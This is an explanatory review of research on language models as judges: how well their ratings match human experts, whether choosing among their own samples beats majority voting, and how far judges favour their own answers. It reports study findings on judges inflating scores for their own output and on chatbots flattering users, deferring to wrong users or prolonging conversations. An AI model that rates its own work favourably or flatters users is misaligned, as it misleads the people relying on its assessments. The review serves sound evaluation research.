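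A model's consistency across repeated ratings is weak evidence that its ratings are accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen for 92%. But Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average of nine human annotators, and Qwen's only 0.34, while the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other. Llama was more consistent than Qwen but a worse judge, and it scored answers 23 points too high on average.

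Noise in the human ratings can't explain these low correlations, since pairs of annotators correlated at 0.97. Agreement that close is unusual for independent scores on a 100-point scale, which is a reason for some caution about the human ratings. The results suggest that the judges lacked ability in some subjects. Both did fairly well on factual questions (0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen) and badly on reasoning (0.08 and 0.13). On maths, Qwen reached 0.51 and Llama 0.03. Both are weak models by current standards, and the answers came from GPT-2, a far weaker one, so these correlations are a poor guide to what frontier judges can do. But even a strong judge's repeatable ratings can be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

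### The spread of quality

A correlation can also be low because the answers are all about equally good. Most of the variation in human scores is then noise, and even an excellent judge's ratings will barely correlate with them. This is an obvious possible explanation for the results in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025).

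One study used a training exercise in which the user negotiates a software contract with a simulated supplier. For each of 23 turns, a person wrote one reply for the supplier and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model wrote another. Thirty-eight people each rated the replies for about half of the turns. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated the same replies with no examples in the prompt. On overall quality, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 for the human-written replies and at −0.001 for the model-written ones.

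A narrow range of human scores can't be the whole reason. When the researchers put six rated examples in the prompt, the correlation with the same human ratings rose to 0.66 on model-written replies, so those ratings must have contained enough real variation for a judge to track. The judge's own scores may have varied too little. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges scoring one response at a time tend to bunch their scores near the top of the scale. Gemini gave every reply full marks for being understandable. If its overall scores for the model-written replies were also nearly constant, the examples may have helped mainly by spreading them out.

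The evidence is too limited for a firm conclusion either way. With 23 replies, the measured correlation can easily fall anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4 even if the true correlation is zero. Examples also helped less, or not at all, on the other qualities. For the model-written replies, six examples raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.28 for how interesting the reply was and from −0.25 to 0.12 for fit with the conversation, but hardly changed it for naturalness and use of background knowledge. The examples came from the same conversation that the judge was rating, so they may have taught it about that conversation rather than about judging. The contrast between human and model text also did not hold for every judge, since Mistral 7B did better on the model-written replies (0.33) than on the human-written ones (0.20).

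Yes/no labels have the opposite problem, because a lack of variety makes agreement look high. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a judge on 105 responses from five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On whether each response contained an accurate description, the judge agreed with the researchers in 102 of the 105 cases. But it had labelled every response accurate, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. Its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was zero.

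### Concrete criteria

Some of the best results come from judges that answer narrow questions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 one requirement at a time, such as not claiming to have a body or a home, and asked whether a response violated it. Six human annotators answered the same question for 90 responses, with two people on each. Claude and a person agreed 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and two people agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well as Claude, while GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.60.

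Some of the nine requirements had few responses in that check, so the researchers ran a second one with 20 responses for each. The overall kappas were a little lower, and the requirements turned out to be very different from one another. These are the kappas for seven of them and for all nine together:

| What the response must not do | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person |
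|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent personal details | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Use "we" as if it were human | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Try to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Express feelings of its own | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Flatter the user | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Defer to a user who is wrong | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Imitate casual human speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
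| All nine requirements | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Claude did best when the violation was explicit in the text, as when a chatbot mentions its childhood. Judging flattery also requires deciding how much praise the user's message deserved. Two people agreed about flattery 90% of the time, but no model judge agreed with people more than 70% of the time. Human disagreement can't explain this gap, because the annotators shared a standard for excessive praise that the judges either lacked or could not apply. Nor can it explain the results for attempts to prolong the conversation, where people agreed almost perfectly and GPT-5.4 was barely better than chance. Assistants often end a response by offering more help, and GPT-5.4 may have differed from people on when such an offer counts as an attempt to prolong the conversation. With 20 responses per requirement, these figures are rough, but the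 differences for flattery and for prolonging the conversation are large.

A yes/no question is therefore not enough to ensure agreement with humans, and a graded score can also agree well with them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on work by models trying to discover scientific laws. The judges' kappas with the experts' combined labels were 0.77 for memorization, 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for a five-level score of structure. Each figure falls within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. Combined labels make a judge's agreement look higher, as averages do, but the judges also agreed with individual experts, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.88.

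### Expert raters and current models

The choice of human raters can affect how accurate a model's ratings appear. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts, a group of lay users and two model judges, one Qwen and one Claude, rated emotional support written by language models. On the three qualities rated, the judges agreed with the experts' average more closely (kappas of 0.63 to 0.72) than the lay users' average did (0.41 to 0.53). Someone who validated the judges only against lay users might have mistaken the disagreement for error by the judges.

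Results in medicine are less encouraging, even with recent frontier models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty and judged five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

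The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the other three systems. Four systems make six pairs, or 30 over the five qualities. Gemini put 22 of the 30 pairs in the physicians' order, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 12, while guessing would get 15 on average. The corresponding values of Kendall's tau, averaged over the five qualities, were 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20. Combining the three judges got 14 pairs in the physicians' order. GPT-5.5 did badly partly because it rated its own answers highly, while the physicians put them last on every quality.

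These are poor results, because errors on single answers tend to cancel out in rankings of whole systems. But they may somewhat understate how well the judges did. The physicians' accuracy ratings for Claude and Gemini differed by less than one percentage point, so their order was close to chance, and a judge that reversed it may not have been wrong. The physicians also disagreed a good deal with each other. Their kappas, calculated with partial credit for near misses, were between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Their ratings were therefore not a precise standard, even though specialists were matched to questions. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it, though this casts more doubt on the tool's win than on the comparison between physicians and judges.

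Results in medicine also vary with the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight judges on five clinical tasks, and none matched the agreement between physicians on all five. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 91% agreement on emergency-room cases, but it and GPT-5 reached only 28–30% on a set of landmark diagnostic cases. Different judges did well on different tasks, so a good result on one clinical task doesn't justify using the same judge on another. *EuroExec* (2026) used more than 4,000 hours of expert time to assess six frontier models on 413 questions about business decisions in Europe. It also found that judges missed critical information and much of the variety in the experts' views.

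The studies suggest that the concreteness of a rating task predicts agreement better than the expertise it requires. Judges came close to experts on scientific laws and emotional support but fell short on clinical and business questions. The tasks differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the clinical and business ratings more often required an overall judgment of practical usefulness. Such a judgment is hard to specify in a prompt, and experts in the clinical study often disagreed about it.

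### From agreement to self-selection

Most of these judges rated text written by other models. Some studies, such as those by Zheng and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, included the judge's own answers but compared them with answers from other systems, mainly to find out which system was better. By contrast, a model that chooses among its own samples has to tell apart answers that share a style and, often, the same mistakes.

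A model whose ratings of other models agree with people's may still describe itself inaccurately. Contreras also gave the 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as how readily they refuse requests. The answers were very stable, but their average correlation with human ratings of the same models was only 0.09. On one trait, how responsive a model is to the user, the self-descriptions correlated much more strongly with the model judges' ratings (0.53) than with the human ratings (0.18). That difference is barely statistically significant, and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits. Giving a general self-description is also a different task from judging a particular output, where the model can use the text itself. Still, checking these self-descriptions against other models' ratings instead of people's would have overstated their accuracy.

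Good average agreement also doesn't show that a judge can pick the best of several similar answers. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare pairs of answers that it had previously given equal scores, it chose the better one 94% of the time when the difference in quality was large and 66% of the time when it was small. The same judge's agreement rate could therefore be high or low depending on the mix of pairs. Best-of-N mostly depends on close pairs, since the strongest candidates are usually similar in quality. But mistakes on close pairs matter less, because the second-best answer is nearly as good.

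A direct test would have people rate several samples from one model for each prompt, then have the same model choose among them. Tiwari's data meet the first requirement, with three answers from one model to each of 100 questions and nine human ratings of each answer. But the judges were two other models, and the published correlations pool all 300 answers, so we can't tell from them how often either judge would have picked the best of the three answers to a question.

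## Experiments in which models choose among their own samples

Experiments usually fix a pool of samples for each question before any judging starts. The model's choice, a random pick, a majority vote and oracle selection then all use the same samples, so any difference between them comes from how the answer was selected and not from which samples were generated.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) used a pool of this kind to measure how accurate a judge has to be. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. A random pick was correct 20.9% of the time, the majority vote 45.5% and the oracle 77.2%. The judge was a program that compared each answer with the known correct one, and Hou flipped some of its verdicts at random. The chosen answer was correct 53.1% of the time with 10% of verdicts flipped and 28.7% with 30% flipped. With half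 flipped, it was correct 21.1% of the time, about the same as a random pick. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 30% results puts accuracy level with the majority vote at about 16% flipped, so this judge would have to get roughly five in six verdicts right to match the vote.

The losses are steep because, on many questions, few of the model's samples are correct. Suppose only one of the 32 samples is correct. A judge with 10% of its verdicts flipped will accept about three of the 31 wrong ones. If it picks at random among the samples it accepts, it finds the correct answer about 27% of the time. When half the samples are correct, the same judge succeeds 90% of the time, but then the vote would usually succeed too. Hou also tried a judge that checked only whether an answer had the required format, which got 21.3% because format is almost unrelated to correctness.

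These figures are only a rough guide to what a model needs when it judges its own work, because its errors are not random. Pooling the verdicts on all samples that share an answer could average out random errors, but it would not remove a mistake the model makes every time.

### Early results

Ren and colleagues tested two of the judging methods described earlier, the multiple-choice question over all the samples and the yes/no question about each one. Google's PaLM 2 wrote four answers to each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human ratings then labelled the answers as truthful or not. Choosing the answer with the highest probability gave a truthful one 48.2% of the time, or 52.8% after a correction for length. Multiple choice gave 58.3% and the yes/no question 59.1%. When GPT-3 both wrote and chose the answers,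 probability gave 67.2%, multiple choice 72.2% and the yes/no question 67.8%.

The ten-point gain over choosing by probability may overstate what self-evaluation added, because choosing by probability may be worse than choosing at random. PaLM 2 tended to give its correct picks lower probabilities than its wrong ones, and the experiment did not include random selection for comparison.

Ren and colleagues focused mainly on selective generation, where a model answers only when its confidence is high and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This requires scores that are comparable across questions. They measured how often a correct pick scored higher than an incorrect pick on another question, where chance is 50%. For PaLM 2, the figure was 53% with the multiple-choice score and 74% with the yes/no score. The best method reached 75%. It chose an answer by multiple choice, scored that answer with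 the yes/no question and subtracted the probability of "None of the above". For GPT-3, no method got above 52%. Its scores therefore gave almost no indication of which questions it had answered correctly, even though it could pick better answers than selection by probability did.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, came to a more negative conclusion about choosing itself. They wanted to know whether models are better at picking out a good answer than at writing one, and put both abilities on one scale:

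DG-DIFF = average score of the chosen answers − average score of random answers from the same pools.

The accuracy of a randomly picked answer measures the model's ability to generate, and the accuracy of the answer it chooses measures its ability to discriminate. The experiment covered 14 models on maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. Letting the model choose produced a statistically significant gain over random picking in only two cases, both on trivia: 3.2 points for Llama 2 70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5. On average, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on maths and 1.0 on trivia.

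A few weak models account for those averages. Llama 2 7B lost 16.9 points on trivia, and without it the trivia average is a gain of 0.2 points. Without the three Llama 2 chat models, the maths average is a gain of 0.3 points. For the four models that Jiang and colleagues single out as among the strongest, 14 of 15 differences were positive, which is unlikely to be due to chance, although most were below two points.

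The scale also can't separate poor judgement from a lack of choice, because the difference is zero whenever a model's samples are all right or all wrong, however well it judges. A random pick from GPT-4 Turbo's samples already scored 93.6% on maths, so even a perfect judge could have added at most 6.4 points, and probably less, since the researchers sampled at a fairly low temperature to get highly probable answers. They did not report an oracle score, which would have shown how much room there was for improvement. When a judge named no valid option, they gave it the score of the worst answer in the pool, but this happened less than 5% of the time in most cases.

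Other checks support their conclusion, at least for the weaker models. Tripling the number of worked examples brought Llama 2 7B Chat from −2.8 to 0.1 on maths but took the 13B version from −5.5 to −6.8. The models did much better when the researchers replaced the wrong answers with obviously wrong ones, such as the answer to a different trivia question. They must therefore have understood the task but had difficulty telling their own plausible mistakes from correct answers.

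Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on next-token prediction may partly explain the weak results. Two models trained instead to fill in missing or corrupted text gained four to six points from choosing on trivia and truthfulness. But these models also had different training data, as the researchers acknowledge, and later models trained on next-token prediction have gained much more.

### Reasoning models on mathematics and code

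In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 256 problems from American mathematics competitions. It then read summaries of its solutions in groups, reasoned about them at length and chose the best in each group. The winners went on to a second round. The researchers repeated the whole selection 32 times with the solutions in different orders and took the most common result. They only prompted the models to select solutions and did not train them for the task.

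| Method | QwQ-32B (% correct) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 60.0 | 71.2 |
| Majority vote of 64 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
| Self-selection | 73.0 | 87.1 |
| Oracle | 85.2 | not reported |

Self-selection beat the vote by 4.6 points for QwQ and 3.1 for DeepSeek, or about 12 and 8 problems. The gains came mostly from the harder of the two competitions. On the easier one, the 30-problem 2025 AIME, QwQ's choices did slightly worse than its vote.

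Repeating the selection was not essential, since QwQ was correct 72.1% of the time with a single selection. Reading solutions side by side seems to have mattered more. When QwQ instead gave each solution its own yes/no verdict, it was correct only 69.1% of the time, barely above the vote. The comparison prompt also told QwQ to group the solutions by their final answers, so it could start from the most common answer and overrule it only when it found a reason to.

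Selection takes a lot of computation that could instead be used to generate more samples. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore compared voting over 32 solutions with generating 16 solutions and running 16 rounds of selection. Selection scored 3.9 points higher for QwQ and 2.7 points higher for DeepSeek. With only eight calls in total, it still scored higher for QwQ but scored 0.4 points lower for DeepSeek. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) later reports training small models for the same task.

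*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper version with five newer open models. Each model wrote three answers and then chose one. An automatic optimiser tuned the prompts for every method within the same budget. Averaged over the models, accuracy on programming problems was 65.7%, against 61.5% for a single answer with a step-by-step prompt. On maths it was 90.5% against 87.9%. On chess puzzles it was 33.0% against 31.0%, which was not a significant difference. The method used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many tokens, with output tokens given more weight because of their higher price.

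On programming, the effect of choosing among three answers ranged from a loss of 4 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to a gain of 18 for GLM 4.7 Flash, compared with a single answer to the step-by-step prompt. Much of this difference comes from the baseline, because the step-by-step prompt had itself raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 10 points and lowered GLM's by 10.5. Compared with a single answer to the plain question, choosing among three raised accuracy by 6 points for DeepSeek and 7.5 for GLM.

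It is also unclear how much of the gain came from judging. The optimiser wrote a separate answering prompt for best-of-three, so the samples themselves may have been better. On the chess puzzles, Google's Gemma 4 gained 12 points, but 97 of its 200 single attempts had run out of tokens before giving an answer. With three attempts, picking one that had finished would have helped a great deal. Leins and colleagues do not report results for a random pick from the three samples, a vote or an oracle, so the experiment shows that the whole procedure can improve results but not that the models chose well.

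### Recalled facts

On questions of fact, self-selection should help when a model can recognise an answer that it can't reliably produce. Davidson and colleagues tested frontier models for this ability on facts with different amounts of web coverage. The models were good at both producing and recognising recent share prices, which are widely published, but often poor at both for lottery numbers. The gap between recognising and producing was largest for facts with intermediate coverage, such as older basketball scores, so choosing among samples should help most with these.

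They illustrate the benefit with two people who disagree about the score of a 2013 game, which GPT 5.4 has a 50% chance of recalling. If it judges each person's proposal separately, at the rates the researchers measured, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both about 10% and neither about 18%. If a coin toss settles the last two cases, the right score wins 84% of the time. Comparing this with direct recall overstates the benefit, because a coin toss alone would pick the right one of two scores half the time but could not produce a score. The calculation also assumes that the two verdicts are independent and that one proposal is correct, whereas in self-selection the correct score may not be among the samples.

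When the researchers changed one of their invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. This should do little harm in self-selection, because a model can choose only among the answers it samples, and these models had almost stopped producing the old answer.

Confusion between similar facts is more of a problem. When the researchers asked whether a song had held a certain place in the American charts in a given week, frontier models rejected a random top-ten song more often than the song that had held that place a week earlier or later. A model that misremembers the chart may well name a song from a neighbouring week. Smaller versions of the frontier models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, so they would probably let more of their own mistakes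 through. Davidson and colleagues did not run best-of-N, so it remains unknown how large the gain would be in practice and whether it would exceed the gain from a vote.

### Selecting or solving

A judge that picks the correct answer may have compared the candidates, or it may have solved the problem again and looked for its own answer among them. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two by also giving the judge the question without the candidates. The Selection Increment is the judge's accuracy when it chooses among the candidates minus its accuracy when it answers without them. If a judge is right 70% of the time with the candidates and 68% without them, the Selection Increment is two points, even if the judge is much more accurate than a majority vote among the candidates.

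The experiments used multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers to each question, and several judges then watched the video and picked one. On the TempCompass benchmark, the majority vote was 79.2% accurate, and the answers picked by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 were 87.2% accurate. The gain came from bringing in a better model, since Muse scored 88.3% when it answered alone, 1.1 points higher than when it chose among the eight samples.

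A second control addresses cases where the judge gives an answer that appears in none of the samples. The usual scoring counts such an answer as a successful selection if it is correct. Muse gave such answers on 4.7% of the TempCompass questions, and its accuracy drops to 83.3% under a stricter scoring that counts only sampled answers. On Video-Holmes, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the vote by 3.1 points under the usual scoring and by 1.8 points under the stricter one, but the 1.8-point lead was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

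A judge with a large Selection Increment can still be less accurate than a vote. On Video-Holmes, the weak model Phi-3.5 was right 32.5% of the time when answering alone and 51.8% when shown the candidates. This increment of 19.3 points was large because Phi-3.5 did so badly alone. The vote was right 58.9% of the time, so using Phi-3.5 as the judge made the final result worse.

Two of the models also judged their own samples. The results, under the usual scoring, were these:

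| Writer and judge | Benchmark | Majority vote (%) | Self-selection minus vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Video-Holmes | 58.9 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TempCompass | 79.2 | +0.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Video-Holmes | 59.5 | +0.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | TempCompass | 87.5 | −0.4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On TempCompass, Qwen picked the most common answer 95% of the time, so its score could not have differed much from the vote's. Its Selection Increment of 28.7 points on Video-Holmes, the largest of any judge there, is misleading because a limit on output length had cut off many of its answers when it worked alone. It scored only 27.7% alone, although the average sample in its own pool was right 55.6% of the time. Its choices scored 3.4 points above that average, almost exactly the vote's gain.

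These controls cast doubt on conclusions about self-evaluation that rest on separate judges. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models gained less from checking their own work than from checking other models' work. One reason may be that a strong judge can solve problems that a weaker writer could not, an advantage no model has over itself. This advantage may also explain Song and colleagues' finding that larger verifiers produce larger gains, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success at picking correct maths answers in the tests by Frick and colleagues. These gains don't show what a model would gain from judging itself, though the distinction needn't matter to someone who only wants the right answer.

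The GenSelect results are more convincing. QwQ both wrote and judged the solutions, so the average accuracy of its samples shows roughly how well it does alone. Its accuracy was 60.0% with a single attempt and 72.1% with a single choice among its samples. It may still have reworked parts of the problem while choosing, but using the same computation for fresh attempts and a vote improved accuracy less.

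The maths and video results may differ because QwQ could look for faulty steps in written solutions, while the judge in the video experiments saw only the final answer letters. It is hard to check a letter without answering the question again, so the video experiments probably understate what a model could gain from reading its own arguments.

### Where self-selection beats voting

The best evidence that self-selection can beat a majority vote comes from reasoning models on competition mathematics, but it covers only two models from 2025 and a few hundred problems. On video questions, self-selection only matched the vote. The studies of recalled facts and programming did not compare the two.

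A method can beat the vote only on questions where the most common answer is wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) examined 472 GSM8K questions for which a model's 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. The vote was nearly perfect when most samples were correct, but when correct samples were a minority it was right 19% of the time, slightly worse than the 22% for a random pick. A judge therefore has to overrule the vote when correct samples are a minority without introducing too many errors when they are a majority.

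The model's own confidence was a poor guide to when to do this. Choosing the most probable sample scored 63.1% on the same questions, compared with 75.4% for the vote. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, both methods scored about 75%.

The accuracy gap between the vote and the oracle indicates how much a better selector could gain, but it can be an overestimate. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) measured gaps of 22.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.8 points for Qwen3 4B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 32 samples per question. Yet a model that guessed at random among four options would almost always choose the correct one at least once in 32 tries. The oracle would count those lucky guesses as successes, but a judge without the relevant knowledge could not identify them. In *Selecting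 or Solving?*, the size of the gap did not predict which judges would beat the vote. The vote's own accuracy was more informative, since no judge beat the vote in the two pools where its accuracy was already above 87%.

A simple vote can't choose among programs, proofs or essays, so a judge only has to do better than a random pick. *FunDM* (2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks, each with about eight attempts by a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Every task had both successful and failed attempts, so a perfect judge would solve all 100. A random pick solved 54.9 on average. Picking the attempt to which a prompted judge gave the highest probability of "yes" solved 74, which closed 42% of the gap. The gain would be smaller if the test included tasks where all attempts succeeded or all failed. For olympiad proofs, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scores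 each of up to three final candidates 48 times, from 0 to 7, and submits the one with the highest average.

Evidence on open-ended writing is weaker, because it usually depends on another model's grades. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B chose among a model's responses to open-ended tasks, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B graded the choice. The gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with four samples to 17.2 with forty, while the average quality of the samples hardly changed. The judges were therefore choosing responses that the grader scored higher. But GPT-OSS-20B belongs to the same model family as the grader, and people might rate the responses differently.

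When the task is creative, models may not choose the samples that people would prefer. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model scores for stories by people and by language models. The scores differed significantly on all 11 qualities measured, and the model judge strongly favoured the machine-written stories. A fixed bonus for machine-written text would not affect self-selection, because every candidate comes from the same model. But if the judge gives higher scores to the features that make a story sound machine-written, it will tend to choose the samples with the most of them.

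## Experiments on whether models favour their own text

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. If it writes the better of two summaries 70% of the time and picks its own 70% of the time, the second figure alone is not evidence of bias. To measure self-preference, researchers therefore have to separate it from quality. Some subtract the rate at which the model's text is better, according to correct answers or human votes. Others compare the model's rating of its own text with other judges' ratings of it. A stricter design compares how the model treats its own text with how it treats equally good text by other models. How much bias researchers find depends heavily on the method they use.

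### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. In the pairwise test, each model saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. It was prompted to choose the summary it preferred and, separately, to identify the one it had written. In the single-text test, the model rated one summary from 1 to 5, or answered yes or no to whether it had written the summary.

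In the pairwise test, GPT-4's average preference for its own summaries was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, where 0.5 means no preference. Human annotators chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. The gap between GPT-4 and the annotators looks large, but GPT-4's averages also include comparisons with human-written summaries, where all three models favoured their own text most strongly. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 on XSUM and 0.43 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 scored close to 0.5, and it reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries swapped places.

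The researchers then fine-tuned the two weaker models to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 XSUM articles raised GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference for its own summaries from 0.58 to 0.90. Training on CNN/DailyMail also raised both XSUM scores, to 0.76 and 0.79. Across the fine-tuned models the two scores rose and fell together, which Panickssery and colleagues took as initial evidence that recognising its own text causes a model to prefer it.

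The control experiments suggest a simpler explanation for why recognition and preference scores move together. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries cut its recognition score on that collection from 0.48 to 0.17 and its preference score from 0.43 to 0.19, although the training had nothing to do with authorship or quality. The prompts for all these tasks were nearly identical and asked for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to answer by one rule, whatever the rule is, may keep using it when the question changes, which would move both scores together.

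The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of individual summaries. They point out that for some pairs of models, the two models' preferences for their own summaries add up to more than 1, so on some articles each model must have preferred its own summary, and both can't be right. But this would also happen if the models had different standards for a good summary and each wrote and judged by its own, without recognising its own text.

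### The control with another model's wrong answer

Later studies used questions with known answers and counted how often a judge picked its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, objected that this method can count ordinary mistakes as self-preference. A model that got a question wrong is less able to judge answers to it, and might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

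Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and leaves the correct answer in place. Self-preference is then

(probability of choosing one's own wrong answer) − (probability of choosing another model's wrong answer).

On the MMLU exam, for example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%, a self-preference of 19.3 percentage points.

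The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect. About half the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own text. On Panickssery and colleagues' summaries, with GPT-5 deciding which were worse, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. This reversal is based on only 59 and 104 summaries. The matching is also loose, since two summaries can both be worse than a third by very different margins.

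The 89.6% mainly reflects how much of the earlier numbers was plain error, and the remaining bias can still be large. A judge that chose at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time, and the control would remove all of that 50%. On MMLU, the remaining bias also grew with model size. It was 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points for Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. On 500 competition maths problems, however, it was slightly below zero for all four Llama models.

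Earlier rates of self-preference measured without such a control are therefore unreliable, as are rankings of judges based on them. On programming problems, for example, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest raw rates of the 11 models, but the highest after the control. Roytburg and colleagues do not rule out self-preference. Most of the models they tested are at least a generation older than current ones.

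### Eight judges of the same medical answers

The strongest recent evidence for a bias comes from Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. Eight models answered the 620 clinical questions that Feng and colleagues had used with physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

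rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author.

A positive value means that a model ranked its own answer closer to first. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The average ranks below follow from the win rates and differences that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Model | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
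| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

The design controls well for quality, because all the judges rank the same answer. It only partly meets the January objection, because random errors in judging can still distort the figure for a single model. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answers at 4.5 on average, which for Qwen 3.8 27B would look like a bias of 2.5 places in its own favour. For a model that writes strong answers, the same errors would look like a bias against its own answers. The errors should therefore roughly cancel over all eight models, and they can't explain the average bias of 1.22 places.

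The experiment could not rule out that a model ranks its own answers highly because it judges with the same mistakes and tastes it writes with. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will make that mistake in its answer and then rank highly any answer that agrees. To separate this from a preference for its own text, the researchers would have needed another model's answer with the same flaw, which they did not have. They also had no correct answers to compare with and had not finished a planned review by physicians. This makes Claude Opus 5's result hard to interpret. It ranked its own answers one place higher than the other judges did, and it may have been right. The other judges already placed them second on average, so it could hardly have raised them further.

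The results for model families suggest that much of the effect comes from preferences that models in a family share. Each developer had two models in the study, and judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If both averages weight all judges equally, the two figures together imply that a judge favoured its own answers by about 1.4 places and its sibling's by about 1.15, relative to judges from other families. Ansari and colleagues caution that their analysis cannot separate the two, so this is a rough estimate. Still, a preference for only its own text would not explain why a judge also favoured its sibling's.

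Some models may be biased against themselves. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with other models' answers that two separate judges had scored as equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, whichever order the two answers were shown in. When it judged pairs of other models' answers, it chose a given answer in both orders 42% of the time.

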